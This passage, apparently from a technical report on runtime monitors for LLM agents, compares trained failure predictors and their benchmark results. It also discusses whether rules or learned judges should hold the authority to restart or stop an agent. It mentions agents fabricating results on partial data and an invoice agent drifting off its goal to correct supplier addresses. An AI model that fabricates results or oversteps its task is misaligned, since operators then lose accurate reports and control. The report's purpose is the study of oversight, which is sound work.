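Partial data remained the hardest case, with the full monitor reducing fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Truncated data produces no error message, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The advising model reviewed steps only after a visible error, though it was stronger than any of the agents.

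### Monitors trained to predict failure

Researchers can also train a monitor on past failures instead of asking a general-purpose model to judge the run. The two monitors below read only the trace, whereas the activation-based monitor described earlier needs access to the agent's model.

*PrefixGuard* uses a small recurrent network that updates its estimate of the risk of failure after each step. The network learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to find where each failure began. A language model helps write the code that parses the traces before training, but the monitor doesn't call a language model while an agent is running.

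The September 2026 edition tests the monitor on four benchmarks. When trained to predict eventual failure, with a target of 10% false alarms, it gave these results:

| Benchmark | Failures detected | Healthy runs flagged | Average share of a failing run left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 88% | 11% | 62% |

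The last column counts missed failures as zero. These alarms come early enough to save much of the cost of a failing run. They also show that a trained monitor can stay close to its false-alarm target and still raise alarms, unlike many of the versions described earlier, which stopped raising them.

The paper also compares the monitor with an untrained judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranked partial runs far less accurately. However, the judge had to predict whether a run would fail within three more steps, without the training that can teach a monitor when runs on a benchmark usually end. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the judge is worse at recognising mistakes.

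The automaton extracted from the monitor's events had between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the setting, and kept about 91% of the network's ranking score. A designer can run a hand-written rule alongside it and track both states. In one test, runs in a particular learned state had a 13.8% chance of failing within three steps. A rule that required a read between every two writes split these runs into three groups, a distinction the automaton had lost. The risk was 9.8% for runs ready to write, 15.8% for those that still needed a read, and 30.8% for those that had broken the rule.

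In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to read the run so far after every step. The model either lets the agent continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible. Training it requires much more detailed labels than a record of success or failure. To obtain them, Zhang and colleagues injected errors into successful runs and had language models propose and verify the decisive step in runs that had failed naturally. Dubey later used the resulting collection, AFTraj-2K.

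On runs held out from training, the monitor identified the exact faulty step in 59.5% of failures and flagged only 2.4% of healthy runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without this training, identified the exact step in 54.0% of failures but flagged 43.2% of healthy runs. The training therefore helped most by reducing false alarms.

Dubey's statistical monitor detected hardly any failures in AFTraj-2K at its alarm threshold, and the learned monitor from Zhang and colleagues did far better. This is the closest available comparison between a fitted monitor and a learned one, but it favors the learned monitor, which was trained on other runs from the same collection, while Dubey's features were designed for different agents.

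The false-alarm rate may also be higher in real use. Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained a tool error or a turn that a language model labeled off-task. Healthy runs often include errors from which the agent recovers, and these might trigger alarms. The collection includes natural failures only if at least two of three model-based checks agreed on the decisive step, so it probably lacks failures that are hard for language models to diagnose.

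The three monitors need different data and have different running costs:

| | Monitor from Dubey | Monitor from *PrefixGuard* | Monitor from Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Healthy runs | Success or failure of each run | Faulty step and responsible agent |
| Runs used for training | At least 15 healthy runs | 4,233 to 24,077 per benchmark | 1,940 |
| Work at each step | Under a millisecond | A small network, with no language-model call | One call to a seven-billion-parameter model |
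| Transfer | Chance-level ranking on another model until recalibrated | Not measured on new tasks or agents | Tested on failures from other agent systems |

Every task in the *PrefixGuard* test sets also appeared in training, although the runs were different. An operator with a stable set of tasks might get similar results, but the tests don't show whether those results would hold if the tasks or the agent changed.

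Zhang and colleagues tested whether their monitor works on other systems, using Who&When, a collection of failed runs from such systems. Their monitor identified the correct step in 57.7% of the runs on which they scored it, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages can't come from the same number of runs, so Zhang and colleagues probably scored each monitor only on runs where it had raised an alarm. If so, their monitor may not have found more errors than GPT-4.1, despite its higher percentage. Who&When contains no successful runs, so the test also can't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms on unfamiliar systems.

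### Who should hold restart authority

An operator can predict and audit fixed rules. The same trace always gives the same verdict, and after an unwanted restart, the operator can find the rule responsible and change it. A learned judge supplied by an outside company may give different verdicts after the company updates the model, even if the agent and its tasks stay the same.

But a rule catches only the kinds of failure its designer anticipated. If the invoice agent starts correcting supplier addresses, it may not break any rule about repeated calls or errors. Dubey's results suggest that a judge would probably notice the change of goal. If only rules can stop the agent, it will keep drifting until it reaches a limit on turns or money.

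A predictable rule can also make the same mistake repeatedly. One rule in Boston and colleagues' accounting system raised a false alarm on every run. An operator can correct such a rule once someone notices the problem, but until then it may interrupt every run of the same kind.

A learned monitor may also repeat the agent's mistake, which is a less visible weakness. If it uses the same model as the agent, it may make the same unsupported assumption. A different model might avoid that, but it can still be misled by what the agent writes, as Advani's judges were.

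An operator could measure how serious this is by comparing the judge's detection rate when it uses the agent's model with its rate when it uses a different one. None of the experiments above isolates this effect. A high average detection rate doesn't show that the effect is small, because the judge may catch obvious failures and still miss those that result from an assumption it shares with the agent.

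The case for giving a learned monitor authority is stronger when a wrong decision does little harm. Unnecessary advice takes up some of the agent's context, and an unnecessary request to revise an answer may lead to one more attempt. But an unnecessary restart can discard hours of work or repeat a payment.

Fixed rules can limit this damage while still letting a learned monitor request a restart. For the invoice task, the supervisor could grant the request only if the batch has had fewer than three attempts and the action log contains no payment with an unknown result. Even if the learned monitor wrongly flagged every run, each batch would get at most three attempts before going to a clerk. This resembles the Simplex architecture, in which the safety proof doesn't depend on the advanced controller being right.

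A limit on restarts doesn't protect against a learned monitor that wrongly cancels an alarm. Cancelling alarms may be worthwhile when a statistical monitor is noisy, as in the example where escalation reduced false alarms from 48 to five. But Dubey's deterministic checks raised no false alarms, so cancelling any of their alarms would have let a failure through. A supervisor can therefore let a judge raise additional alarms without letting it cancel those from such checks.
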